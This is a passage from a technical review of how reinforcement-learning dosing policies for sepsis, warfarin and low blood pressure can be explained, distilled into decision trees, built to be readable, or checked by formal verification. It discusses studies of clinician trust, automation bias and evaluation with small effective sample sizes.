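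Warnings could also do harm. When the system wrongly listed good treatments as ones to avoid, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. This drop is a sign of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin condition.

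Explanations can strengthen automation bias if people treat them as a sign of quality without examining them. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, with no apparent difference between good and poor explanations. They also cite a study of antidepressant prescribing in which explanations didn't stop clinicians from following deliberately bad recommendations.

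To test whether explanations help doctors catch subtle errors in sepsis dosing, an experiment would need to show explanations to only some of the doctors and include advice that experts had independently judged good or poor. None of the four main experiments did both.

| Experiment | Compared advice with and without an explanation | Independently separated good advice from poor |
|---|---|---|
| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No |
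| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No |
| Festor and colleagues | No, every recommendation had the same four kinds | Yes, with extreme errors |
| *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* | No, it compared formats of advice | Yes, with subtler errors |

The four experiments support relying on doctors to catch most gross errors, although doctors in the simulation failed to stop 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. There is no similar support for relying on them to catch subtle errors. None of the experiments tested a faithful explanation of a deep policy's dose. The explanations in two of them described how the AI Clinician had grouped patients, the simulation used a fictitious system, and the largest experiment used death rates among similar patients.

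### What clinicians ask for and what they use

Clinicians often say they want explanations. Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues interviewed nine intensive care clinicians and nurses in three London hospitals for *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*. The interviewees said they would need a clear rationale for the AI's results. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians in one American health system and interviewed 11. These clinicians also favoured systems that gave a transparent rationale, and 63% preferred recommendations with links to evidence.

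In experiments, however, how highly clinicians rate an explanation has been a poor guide to how they use it. After the 2023 dosing experiment, trainees rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 out of 5 on average, and senior doctors at 1.97. Doctors who gave higher ratings didn't follow the explained advice any more closely. In the simulation, doctors rated the explanations as a whole much higher, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each kind of explanation didn't match how often they had looked at that kind.

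Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. Developers shouldn't treat a high satisfaction score as evidence that an explanation makes prescribing safer. But whether doctors follow the advice is also a poor measure of an explanation's usefulness. Suppose an explanation lists the inputs behind a recommendation for more fluid, and a doctor notices that the list omits the patient's worsening chest X-ray. She withholds the fluid and later rates the explanation as very useful. The experiment would record a high rating and low agreement with the AI, although the explanation did what it should. A better test would measure whether explanations lead doctors to accept more good advice and reject more bad advice.

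Some of what clinicians want could make a controller less informative. The people Micocci and colleagues interviewed preferred suggestions that matched their own views. One participant in the 2023 think-aloud study said a system could win him over by making the same decision as him 95% of the time. Such a controller might save a doctor from being woken at night, but it would rarely reveal a mistake in the doctor's usual practice. Darla and colleagues found that 73% of clinicians were more accepting when the display did not openly mention AI. A hospital could raise acceptance that way, but it would be hiding something doctors need to know to judge the advice.

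Clinicians' stated trust also depends on the patient. In the survey, 75% trusted AI for stable patients, but only 44% did for patients in intensive care or the emergency department. Yet the five physicians and advanced practice providers whom Darla and colleagues took through a sepsis case were sceptical of advice on routine first steps and more open to it on harder decisions, such as which vasopressor to use. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but the contrast makes sense because doctors already know what to do in simple cases. They have more use for advice in difficult ones, where mistakes are also more dangerous and harder to notice.

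Many clinicians wanted evidence about results as well as reasons for individual doses. The doctors in the 2023 dosing experiment rated the importance of randomised trials in deciding whether to use an AI system at an average of 3.33 out of 5, compared with 3.01 for observational evidence. Several participants in the think-aloud study said they would decide how far to trust such a system by reading about its methods and validation before using it. They expected to overrule even a system they trusted when their own judgement of a patient differed.

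## Can a trained network be translated into readable rules?

Developers can train a simple, readable model to copy a network's choices, a process called *distillation*. The copy is usually a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a dose. For the pneumonia patient at noon, a tree might test whether blood pressure is below 65, then whether the patient needs more oxygen than in the morning, and end at "low dose of norepinephrine, no fluid". A doctor can check both conditions quickly and see how they combine, which Shapley values don't show. But the tree is a separate policy and may choose different doses from the network.

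### How the copying works

Distillation usually takes five steps:

1. Collect a large set of patient states, ideally ones the policy will meet in use.
2. Run the network on each state and record the dose it chooses.
3. Give extra weight to states where a wrong dose would lose the most Q-value.
4. Fit a tree with a limited number of levels to the weighted states.
5. On states kept out of the fitting, measure the tree's *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it chooses the same dose as the network. Then estimate how well the tree would perform as a policy in its own right.

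Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced the weighting in step 3 as part of an algorithm named VIPER. The weight of a state s is

weight(s) = Q-value of the network's chosen dose − lowest Q-value of any dose

Suppose the chosen dose has a Q-value of 0.80 in two states, while the worst dose has a Q-value of 0.78 in the first and 0.30 in the second. VIPER weights each state by the difference, which is 0.02 in the first and 0.50 in the second, so it draws the second state 25 times as often when it samples data for the tree.

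Bastani and colleagues used a small artificial problem to show why counting how often a policy agrees with the best one isn't enough. A policy that always moves left matches the best policy in all but one of the states it visits but receives no reward, while one that always moves right differs from the best policy almost everywhere and receives nearly the full reward. The weighting also made trees smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and endpoints) for a perfect score, while the same kind of copying without weights needed 7,967.

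The weights are less trustworthy in dosing because the lowest Q-value in a state may belong to a dose that clinicians never gave to such patients, and the network's estimates are least reliable for those doses. With conservative Q-learning, a large weight may mean only that one of the 25 doses was rare in the records.

Step 1 is also harder in a hospital than in a game. Once a tree makes a mistake, the patient may enter a state that the network would have avoided, and a tree fitted only to states the network reached has no examples of it. VIPER therefore lets each new tree play the game, labels the states it reaches with the network's choices, adds them to the data and fits another tree. For Pong, it did this 80 times and kept the best tree. Developers can do the same with simulated patients, but they can't let draft trees treat real ones. A fidelity score from hospital records measures how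 often the tree matches the network on patients treated by doctors, and the match may be worse once the tree sets the doses.

### How large is a readable tree?

A decision tree can be printed in full and still be too long to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes 15-level trees that copy the networks of cooperating agents. Each tree has about 1,800 tests and 1,801 endpoints, so a safety engineer who spent one minute on each endpoint would need 30 hours. A doctor with one patient would follow only one path of at most 15 tests, so the same tree might be usable at the bedside but impractical to review as a whole. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that a program can always list the rules behind one action of a VIPER tree, but people can't work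 through a deep tree themselves.

Limiting a tree's size can make it perform worse than the network it copies. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 endpoints performed about as well as their networks on most control tasks, but much worse on two complex ones, simulated running and walking. For one of these, Bastani and colleagues had come within about 4% of the network's score with 9,757 nodes. In a spacecraft-landing game, the pruned tree did much better than its network, possibly because the network had overfitted its training data. Copying can therefore improve a policy, but the copy is then a poor guide to what the network does.

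For a sepsis policy with 25 dose combinations, a tree that uses them all needs at least 25 endpoints, and so at least five levels. Better methods for fitting trees might bring larger trees closer to that minimum. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

### What a high fidelity score can hide

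Suppose a decision tree matches a sepsis dosing network on 95% of decisions (its fidelity), and each patient needs 12 decisions over 48 hours. If errors are independent, the chance that the tree matches the network on all 12 is 0.95¹², or 54%. Almost half of the patients would get at least one dose that the network wouldn't have chosen. In practice, errors tend to cluster. In the extreme case, the tree matches every decision for 95% of patients and none for the other 5%. Fidelity is 95% in both cases, so developers should also report how many patients have a mismatch and how many mismatches each of them has.

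Clustering matters most when the affected patients have something in common. Suppose 200 of 10,000 test decisions concern patients with severe heart failure. The network withholds fluid from these patients, but the tree has no branch for heart failure and gives each of them a litre. If the tree matches the network in the other 9,800 decisions, its fidelity is 98%. Limiting the tree's size makes this kind of error likely, because a branch for 2% of the decisions can raise fidelity by at most two percentage points, and the fitting algorithm may gain more by splitting a common group.

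VIPER's weighting can help here. If the heart failure cases have 25 times the weight of the others, they make up about a third of the sampled data, and a tree with no rule for them scores only 66% on that data. But the weighting helps only if the network's Q-values reflect the danger of the extra fluid. Developers can also measure fidelity separately for groups that clinicians name in advance, such as patients with heart failure, kidney failure or very low blood pressure.

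A copy can also disagree with the original model where two options are close. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) tests copies of models that select people for a hypothetical health programme with places for 70% of those eligible. One model and its tree copy both selected 77% of the people chosen by either. Near the cut-off, the tree tended to rank people in the opposite order from the model (rank correlation −0.37). A tree that copied a different model did better, with 91% overlap and a correlation of 0.60 near the cut-off. For a dosing policy, mismatches between near-equal doses may do little harm, but an auditor shouldn't use the tree to explain why the network preferred one of them.

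### A sepsis policy that agrees with doctors nine times in ten

In *From Black Box to Bedside*, written for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Lan, Yu and Charles applied distillation to sepsis. They trained deep Q-networks on MIMIC-III records and distilled them into decision trees by three methods: greedy, probabilistic and Q-regression. Judging by the names, the trees were fitted to the dose the network ranked highest, to a probability for each dose, and to the Q-values, respectively. The trees had a fidelity of at least 99.8%. If errors were independent, a tree with 99.8% fidelity would match the network on all 12 decisions for about 98% of patients.

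The abstract calls the trees shallow and human-readable but doesn't give the number of levels or endpoints, so a hospital can't judge whether its doctors could read one. Still, a shallow tree could reach the reported fidelity only if the network's choices follow a simple pattern across the test cases.

Lan and colleagues also added a training penalty for departing from the doses that clinicians had given. Agreement with clinicians rose from 23.1% of decisions to 90.6%, and the policy's estimated value did not fall. Higher agreement makes the policy much easier to evaluate from past records. If each decision matched independently, about 5,200 of 17,000 patients would match the policy through 12 decisions at 90.6% agreement, while practically none would at 23.1%. With so few matches for the earlier network, the claim that the penalty did not lower the policy's value is weak.

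A policy that agrees this often differs from doctors in about one decision in 11, and any improvement on their practice has to come from those decisions. If most of them involve neighbouring dose ranges, the controller may do little more than make dosing slightly more consistent. If they concern a group of patients whom doctors often undertreat, it could meaningfully improve those patients' treatment. An overall agreement score can't distinguish these cases. Developers could distinguish them by finding the endpoints of the tree where its doses differ most from the recorded ones and asking clinicians to review those rules.

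A natural comparison for rules extracted from a Q-network is a readable tree fitted directly to clinicians' choices, as in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*. If that tree agrees with doctors as often and has the same estimated value, a hospital gains nothing from training a Q-network first. *Position* criticises the field for often omitting such comparisons with ordinary supervised learning.

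Very high agreement should also prompt a check of the inputs. The simulation experiments found that doctors choose widely different doses for identical patients, so it would be surprising if a patient's condition alone predicted the exact combination out of 25 nine times in ten. Earlier doses probably explain some of the agreement, since doctors often continue the current treatment. The network may also be receiving part of the doctor's decision as an input. The widely copied preparation of the MIMIC-III sepsis data includes the fluid given during the current four-hour step among the patient's measurements. *Position* removed this variable for its experiments because it is part of the action. A network that receives it can match the doctor's fluid dose by copying its input, but at the bedside that figure doesn't exist until the doctor has decided.

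### A warfarin network reduced to three rows

Researchers have translated a warfarin-dosing network completely into a table that fits on a card. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding, and the dose people need can vary more than twentyfold. Doctors adjust the dose using the INR, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3.

Anzabi Zadeh, Street and Thomas (2024), in *An Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Warfarin Maintenance Dosing*, trained a network on virtual patients over 90-day courses of treatment. A standard protocol set the first doses, and the network then adjusted the dose every seven days. It chose one of 21 percentage changes based on the current and previous INR, the last dose and how long the patient had taken that dose.

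Before copying the network, the team simplified its choices with two techniques that they call *action forging*. One adds a training penalty that pushes the weights behind an option towards zero, which removes options the policy doesn't need. The other gradually raises the score for leaving the dose alone and lowers the scores for small changes. The original network used seven of its 21 options and changed the dose at every visit. After action forging, it used three options and left the dose unchanged at 62% of visits.

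The team then fitted a decision tree with the current INR as its only input and merged redundant endpoints by hand. This was the final protocol:

| INR | Change in dose |
|---|---|
| 2.27 or below | Increase by 60% |
| Above 2.27 and up to 2.94 | None |
| Above 2.94 | Decrease by 50% |

They compared it with two existing protocols, Aurora and Intermountain, which have 8 and 11 possible decisions. The results below are the share of time virtual patients spent in the target range. Aurora did better than Intermountain.

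| Sensitivity to warfarin | Original network | After action forging | Three-row table | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.8% | 84.4% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| Sensitive | 85.7% | 86.4% | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| Highly sensitive | 83.8% | 82.0% | 49.3% | 27.0% |
| All patients | 84.5% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 68.8% |

Reducing the number of options barely affected performance. Replacing the network with the tree did reduce it, almost entirely for sensitive patients. This is probably because the tree uses only the current INR, while the network could also use the previous INR and dose to estimate how strongly a patient responds. For example, a highly sensitive patient might take 2 mg a day and have an INR of 2.2. The tree raises the dose to 3.2 mg. A week later the INR is 3.6, and the tree halves the dose to 1.6 mg. The INR then falls below 2.27, and the tree raises the dose again.

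A similar problem appears in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), where a network balanced a pole with smoothly varying forces. A decision-tree copy of the network also kept the pole up, but it did so by switching rapidly between a few fixed forces. Checking only whether the pole stayed up would miss this difference, which could matter a great deal when dosing a vasopressor.

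A clinician could spot the weakness of the warfarin table by reading it. The table increases the dose by 60% at an INR of 2.2 and halves it at an INR of 3.0, though both values are within the target range. Aurora's routine adjustments don't exceed 10%. Very few people could have found this weakness by inspecting the network's weights.

But the clinician's objection wouldn't show that the table is worse. In the simulation, the table outperformed Aurora in every group, which Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues attribute partly to its faster response. That comparison used only virtual patients from the same model used to train the network. Time in range also counts an INR of 3.1 and an INR of 6 the same, although the second carries a much greater risk of bleeding. The team also notes that a different group of patients might have produced different cut-offs.

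### Run the tree, or keep the network?

A hospital with a readable tree can let the tree set the doses, or it can keep the network running and use the tree to audit the network. If the tree sets the doses, the auditor has read the actual policy. Fidelity to the network then matters much less, because the tree only needs to be a good policy. The tree can still be wrong. If it was copied from one training run, it preserves the chance effects of that run, including the effects of random starting weights that Lu and colleagues found. It also repeats any mistakes the network learned from confounded records. But reviewers can see the resulting rules, and engineers can change them.

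Bastani and colleagues had to make such a change to a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of Pong. They found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. They added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer move in that situation, then checked the tree again and found no remaining way to lose. The original network didn't have this flaw, but they couldn't tell whether it had others.

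If they had kept the network in use, the audit would have found a fault in the tree that the network didn't have, and repairing the tree would have left the network unchanged. Finding no faults in the tree wouldn't have shown that the network had none, either. Similarly, an auditor who reads a sepsis tree with 98% fidelity has seen rules that give the network's dose in 98 of 100 cases, but knows little about the other two.

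Some designs combine readable rules with a learned model. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a language model that supervises another system. Once the language model has confirmed a rule in more than one episode, a printable decision tree handles the cases that rule covers, and the language model handles the rest. A hospital could replace the language model with a dosing network, but then the network, which clinicians can't easily read, would handle the unfamiliar patients. Sending those patients to a doctor would avoid this but interrupt doctors more often.

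If the tree performs as well as the network for every important group of patients, the hospital has little reason to keep the network. If it does much worse for some group, it has left out something the network uses for those patients, and reading the tree won't reveal what. The three-row table did as well as the network for virtual patients with normal sensitivity to warfarin, so a clinic could use it instead for them. But for highly sensitive patients, the network kept the INR in range 84% of the time and the table 49%, so a doctor who had studied the table would still not know how the network doses them.

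## Can a dosing policy be built to be readable from the start?

A developer can avoid the gap between a network and its readable copy by using a readable policy to set the dose directly. Researchers have tried several versions of this idea, mostly for low blood pressure and sepsis.

### Learning only where clinicians disagree

A policy that makes few decisions is easier to review. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed a policy for low blood pressure that makes its own choices in only 19 clinical situations. They used hourly records of 15,653 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, keeping only the hours when mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg. The policy chooses whether to give fluid, a vasopressor, both, or neither. It doesn't set amounts, so it covers only the first part of a dosing decision.

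The team built it in five steps:

1. A random forest picked the 20 variables that best predicted clinicians' treatment, and clinicians added others they considered important.
2. A program learned a weight for each variable, so that patients with similar weighted measurements tended to have received the same treatment.
3. The team kept the moments when at least 20 very similar patients had received one treatment and at least 20 had received another.
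4. They grouped these moments into regions. They split a region if patients given different treatments also had clearly different measurements, or if patients often left it and soon returned.
5. They counted how patients moved between regions after each treatment and calculated the best option in each region. Elsewhere, the policy follows usual practice.

Step 4 reduces confounding by severity, but the team may have brought some of it back by combining everything a patient received during one stay in a region into a single action. A patient whose blood pressure recovers within an hour may leave the region before anyone starts a drug, and so counts as untreated. A patient who stays for six hours has more time to receive both fluid and a vasopressor. "No treatment" could therefore look better than it is.

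The policies had better estimated results than clinicians, with effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts on the same data reached a few hundred at most. The policies can differ from clinicians only in the 19 regions, so there are fewer probability ratios to multiply. The team also capped the largest weights, which raises the effective sample size but can bias the estimate.

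With so few recommendations, clinicians could examine each one. In one region, blood pressure was only slightly low and lactate and urine output were unremarkable. Two policies trained on mortality recommended no treatment there, while the policy trained to raise blood pressure agreed with the clinicians, who usually gave a vasopressor. A reviewer can see that the recommendation in this region depends on the choice of reward.

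In another region, patients needed a lot of oxygen and had already received large amounts of both drugs. The policy recommended more of both, but clinicians often withheld fluid, perhaps to protect the lungs. The doctor treating the pneumonia patient at noon would probably object for the same reason.

For the patients with the lowest pressures, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients would probably do badly whatever clinicians did. Confounding could produce the same recommendation if doctors treated mainly the sickest of them. Either way, a doctor would notice this recommendation within minutes of looking at the chart, but could easily miss it in a deep policy. The team also read the notes of 50 patients whose clinicians had chosen differently from the policy, but found general plans and no reasons for specific decisions, so they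 couldn't tell why the choices differed.

Zhang and colleagues wrote their three rewards by hand. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez instead used inverse RL to infer a reward from the treatment of 16,502 patients. A network is trained to distinguish recorded treatment from treatment chosen by a policy, and the program adjusts the reward until the two are hard to tell apart. The reward is a table that assigns a value to each combination of ranges, such as low blood pressure with low urine output. This let an intensive care specialist check the apparent goals. He agreed with some, including features he might have forgotten to list, and thought others might be artefacts. Three ranges for each of 18 measurements would give 387 million combinations, so the method pushes most values to zero. A policy that optimizes a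 readable reward can still be hard to read.

### Starting from what clinicians usually do

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson and colleagues fit a decision tree to clinicians' recorded choices instead of using RL. Each endpoint of the tree groups patients whom clinicians tend to treat alike, and the policy recommends the most common treatment for everyone in the group. If 60% of patients at one endpoint received low-dose norepinephrine, 25% received fluid and 15% received neither, the policy would recommend low-dose norepinephrine for all of them. A looser version allows the two or three most common treatments in their usual proportions. Another chooses whichever of these had the best average outcome.

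Patients often stay on the same treatment, so the previous treatment can dominate a decision tree. The same rules then reappear in several branches. Matsson and colleagues used separate trees for the first treatment, whether to change it, and what to change it to. They tested this on data from 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who had eight treatment options, and 11,482 patients with sepsis.

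In rheumatoid arthritis, giving the most common treatment was associated with disease activity about 1.8 points lower than under current practice, on a scale where a score of 10 separates low from moderate activity. The effective sample size was 406, compared with 779 for current practice. In sepsis, the same approach had a slightly higher estimated value than current practice, but its effective sample size was only 64 out of 2,297.

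A policy that copies the majority of clinicians could improve on them by removing individual doctors' unusual mistakes. But if doctors depart from common practice mainly for sicker patients, a policy that always follows the majority would look better because the evaluation gives those patients no weight. The design also limits what the policy can discover, because if most clinicians undertreat some group of patients, the policy will too.

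### Offering several doses instead of one

A *set-valued policy* returns a list of acceptable doses and leaves the choice to the clinician, who can use information the program lacks. The policy doesn't explain why the doses are acceptable.

Listing every dose with a Q-value within 5% of the best is risky, because each Q-value is calculated on the assumption that every later dose will be the best one. If the clinician always picks the dose with the lowest Q-value on the list, the losses can multiply. In the worst case, 12 such choices would reduce a 90% chance of survival to 0.9 × 0.95¹², or 49%.

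The method Tang and colleagues developed for sepsis accounts for this. It first estimates the value of the best policy. It then recalculates each dose's value as if the clinician will choose the worst dose on every later list, and keeps the dose only if this cautious value is within 5% of the best. They proved that this works if patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Neither condition holds in their sepsis data, where patients can return to a state and death scores −100, so the 5% limit is not guaranteed.

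On average, the lists included more alternatives for healthier patients than for sicker ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of dose affects the outcome less when a patient is stable, which would mean clinicians have more options when the choice matters less. The lists sometimes had gaps, so a clinician could see a low and a high dose of vasopressor but nothing in between. This was partly because the method excluded doses that clinicians had rarely given to similar patients.

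Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, studied single decisions, where later choices don't complicate the calculation. One of their methods estimates a range for the average outcome of each treatment, finds the highest lower limit, and keeps every treatment whose upper limit reaches it. In this invented example, the highest lower limit is 78%:

| Dose | Estimated survival | On the list? |
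|---|---|---|
| Low | 78–86% | Yes |
| Medium | 74–84% | Yes |
| High | 60–75% | No |
| Very high, given to only three patients | 29–100% | Yes |

The very high dose stays on the list because so little is known about it. To a doctor, it would look as acceptable as the low dose unless the display also showed how much data supports it.

The value of a list depends on how clinicians choose from it, so Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues calculate it under different assumptions, such as random choice or choice in line with past practice. They applied a second method to 18,538 cycles of hormone treatment for in-vitro fertilisation, with six dose levels. Most patients had several acceptable doses, and when they tightened the lists, high doses dropped out first. A clinician could then choose the lowest listed dose to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. For transfusion after major injuries,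 estimated survival was close to that under clinicians' own decisions, and the best-performing policy left the choice entirely to the clinician in 15% of test cases.

### Rules combined with a network

*Delphi*, a sepsis system that Tao, Qin and colleagues presented at the 2026 AAAI artificial intelligence conference, combines written rules with a deep Q-network. It sorts measurements into categories such as low, normal and high, and groups patients by which organ system is failing. For each group, the team used an algorithm to infer from past records which measurements affect which others. A neural network uses these relationships to summarise the patient's condition.

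Some of Delphi's rules come from clinical guidelines and others from a deep Q-network trained beforehand. One example rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. For a patient with a pressure of 55 mmHg and a lactate of 3.8 mmol/L, Delphi scores the match at about 0.9 for pressure and 0.7 for lactate. It multiplies these scores by the rule's learned weight, here 0.8, to get a support of 0.504. Delphi then chooses a dose by combining the support for each dose with the network's Q-values.

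A doctor can read the example rule and check both measurements. But when a recommendation matches a rule, the doctor can't tell whether the rule or the network determined it. A rule with a learned weight also doesn't exclude a dose as a fixed limit would.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the explanation from the patient's measurements, the map of causes, the Q-values, the rules that apply and the relevant guidelines. Eight intensive care physicians of varying seniority rated Delphi's decisions and the treating doctors' decisions without being told which were which. The paper's text describes 50 patients rated at every time step, but the caption of the results chart refers to 10 treatments. All scores except adoption and reviewing time are on a seven-point scale. The doctors' satisfaction and effectiveness scores below are calculated from the percentage gains in the paper.

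| | Delphi | Treating doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Would adopt the decision | 83.75% | 78.00% |
| Understandability | 5.40 | 4.96 |
| Trust | 5.20 | 4.78 |
| Satisfaction | 5.03 | 4.60 |
| Safety | 5.01 | 4.54 |
| Effectiveness | 4.90 | 4.50 |
| Time spent reviewing | 12.1 seconds | 4.18 seconds |

Physicians most often rejected Delphi's advice because it left out key factors (30%). They also rejected it because the treatment was too simple (25%), the explanation was unclear (20%), their own experience favoured something else (15%), or the advice seemed unsafe (10%).

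In another blinded comparison, with 30 items, physicians rated Delphi with its explanations against an RL system without any. Delphi scored 4.8 for understandability and the other system 4.5. It also led by 0.2 or 0.3 points on trust, safety, satisfaction and effectiveness.

The differences are small, there were only eight raters, and the main paper reports no significance tests. The blinding may not have worked well, because an explanation shows which system made the recommendation. Tao and colleagues interpret the longer reviewing time as a sign of reflection, but the physicians may just have had more to read. The other RL system differed in both its treatments and its explanations, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them raised the scores. Recommendations with no explanation still scored 4.5 for understandability, so the physicians may have been judging whether the treatment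 looked familiar.

None of these ratings measures faithfulness, and the main paper reports no test of it. The language model receives accurate information about the decision, but it could still emphasize a rule that barely affected the dose. One test would be to remove a rule and see whether the explanation changes when the dose does. Another would be to give the language model the wrong dose for a patient. If its explanation were just as convincing, physicians' trust in its explanations would be misplaced.

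### Does readability cost performance?

A sufficiently large network can reproduce almost any decision tree, so the best possible network should be at least as good as the best possible tree. But developers have to find a good policy from limited and confounded records, and a more flexible program has more ways to fit flukes in those records. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a readable policy performs worse in practice.

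Matsson and colleagues compared readable policies with deep RL policies on the same sepsis patients. Their reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, so each estimated value corresponds to a survival rate.

| Policy | Estimated value | Implied survival | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' practice | 71.6 | 85.8% | 2,297 |
| Readable: most common dose | 74.1 | 87.1% | 64 |
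| Readable: three most common doses | 75.1 | 87.6% | 629 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 94.7% | 1.7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 91.5% | 19 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 83.7% | 6.5 |
| Random doses | 97.9 | 99.0% | 1.6 |

The deep Q-network has a much higher estimated value than the readable policies, but this estimate is unreliable because its effective sample size is about two patients. The estimate for random dosing, which also has an effective sample size of about two, implies that choosing doses at random would save 99% of patients. In rheumatoid arthritis, random treatment also had a higher estimated value than every policy learned by RL.

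The comparison doesn't show that the readable policies are better, either. By a rough calculation, with an effective sample of 64, the survival rate is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, while the apparent gain over clinicians is just over one point. With 629 patients, the uncertainty is still about 2.6 points and the gain is 1.8. Delphi's results have a similar weakness, since its estimated value ranged from 0.71 to 1.47 depending on the evaluation method, and that of one version of the AI Clinician ranged from −0.84 to 0.94.

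Researchers can more reliably measure how well a model predicts clinicians' choices, because the records show those choices. Matsson and colleagues used a score on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In rheumatoid arthritis, their combination of trees scored 94.9, compared with 91.8 for a recurrent network that received each patient's full history. In sepsis, the best tree scored 86.9 and the network 88.1. The readable models therefore predicted clinicians' choices about as well as the networks or better. These scores don't show whether a deep policy could find better treatments than clinicians use.

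A simulator can test this directly. The warfarin simulations came close to doing so, but the readable table had fewer inputs than the network, so its worse results for highly sensitive patients may not be due to its readable form. A fairer test would also give a decision tree the previous INR and dose.

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to run such tests. A program learns from a fixed set of simulated records and then treats new patients in the same simulator. Developers could train a tree and a deep network on the same records and compare their results without importance weights. The results would apply to real patients only to the extent that the simulator matches them.

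### Is a simple structure enough?

A short list of rules can still be unreadable if its inputs have no clinical meaning. Suppose a developer fits a decision tree with five tests to the 128-number summary in Sun and Tang's sepsis policy. One rule might be "if number 17 is above 0.3, give norepinephrine", which a doctor could follow but couldn't check against the patient.

Zhang and colleagues' policy has a milder form of this problem. Its 19 recommendations are easy to read, but assigning a patient to a region requires learned weights and a clustering program. The team suggests that, after further testing, hospitals could turn the recommendations into guidelines that need no computer at the bedside. Someone would first have to describe each region in terms a doctor can apply, such as "pressure below 60, high oxygen needs, and at least two litres of fluid already given". These descriptions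 would include some patients whom the program had placed in other regions, so the team would have to evaluate the policy again.

Developers can often avoid learned summaries by choosing the inputs themselves. Matsson's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), compared ways of representing a patient's history in four treatment problems, including sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis. Readable models that used the latest information and a few simple summaries of the past predicted clinicians' choices about as well as black-box models. An input such as "total fluid in the past 24 hours" has a clear meaning, and a nurse can check it against the chart.

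A policy's size also affects how readable it is, as the distilled trees with 1,800 tests showed. Splitting one large tree into two, one for whether to change treatment and one for what to change it to, can remove repeated rules, but the doctor then has to follow both trees. A hospital could test whether a policy is readable by giving doctors the printed rules and the records of 20 new patients, then asking which dose the policy would recommend for each. If many answers were wrong, or each took ten minutes, the rules would be too complicated to use at the bedside, even if the developers found them simple.

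## Can a controller be audited by proof and testing instead of reading?

Even if nobody can read a policy, engineers can run it on every state in a model of the patient and calculate the results. This can show, for example, how many patients would eventually receive both drugs under the low blood pressure policy, which a doctor couldn't tell from reading all 19 of its recommendations. But the results are only as accurate as the patient model. Other checks rely on dose limits or on a trusted program for comparison, and those can be wrong too.

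### Calculating where a policy leads

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model. For dosing, the model is a table of states, doses and transition probabilities like the one behind the AI Clinician. The check has four steps:

1. Fix the policy, so that each state has exactly one dose.
2. Begin at the starting state and follow every possible transition until no new states appear. This gives a chain of all the states a patient could reach under the policy.
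3. Label the states in clinical terms, such as "low blood pressure" or "survived".
4. Describe an event using those labels and calculate its probability.

The event can involve a sequence. For example, P(¬high_sofa U survived), where ¬ means "not" and U means "until", is the probability that a patient survives without first passing through a state with a high organ failure score.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, gives a small example with two possible first treatments. The first leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7. The second leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. Patients in the intermediate state survive with probability 0.8. The overall chances of survival are

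first treatment: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

second treatment: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

Suppose the true figure is 0.6 instead of 0.8. Survival with the first treatment drops to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.72. If the hospital requires at least 80% survival, the policy passes with the first estimate and fails with the second, although both calculations are correct.

Some conclusions are less sensitive to the estimate. The first treatment is better than the second whatever the chance x of surviving the intermediate state, because 0.3 + 0.7x is always larger than 0.4x. An auditor can calculate how wrong an estimate would have to be to change a conclusion. Here, the policy fails the 80% requirement if x is below about 0.71 instead of the estimated 0.8. If the 0.3 is also wrong, perhaps because doctors gave the first treatment mainly to healthier patients, the ranking of the treatments could change too.

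### A sepsis policy with the best possible score

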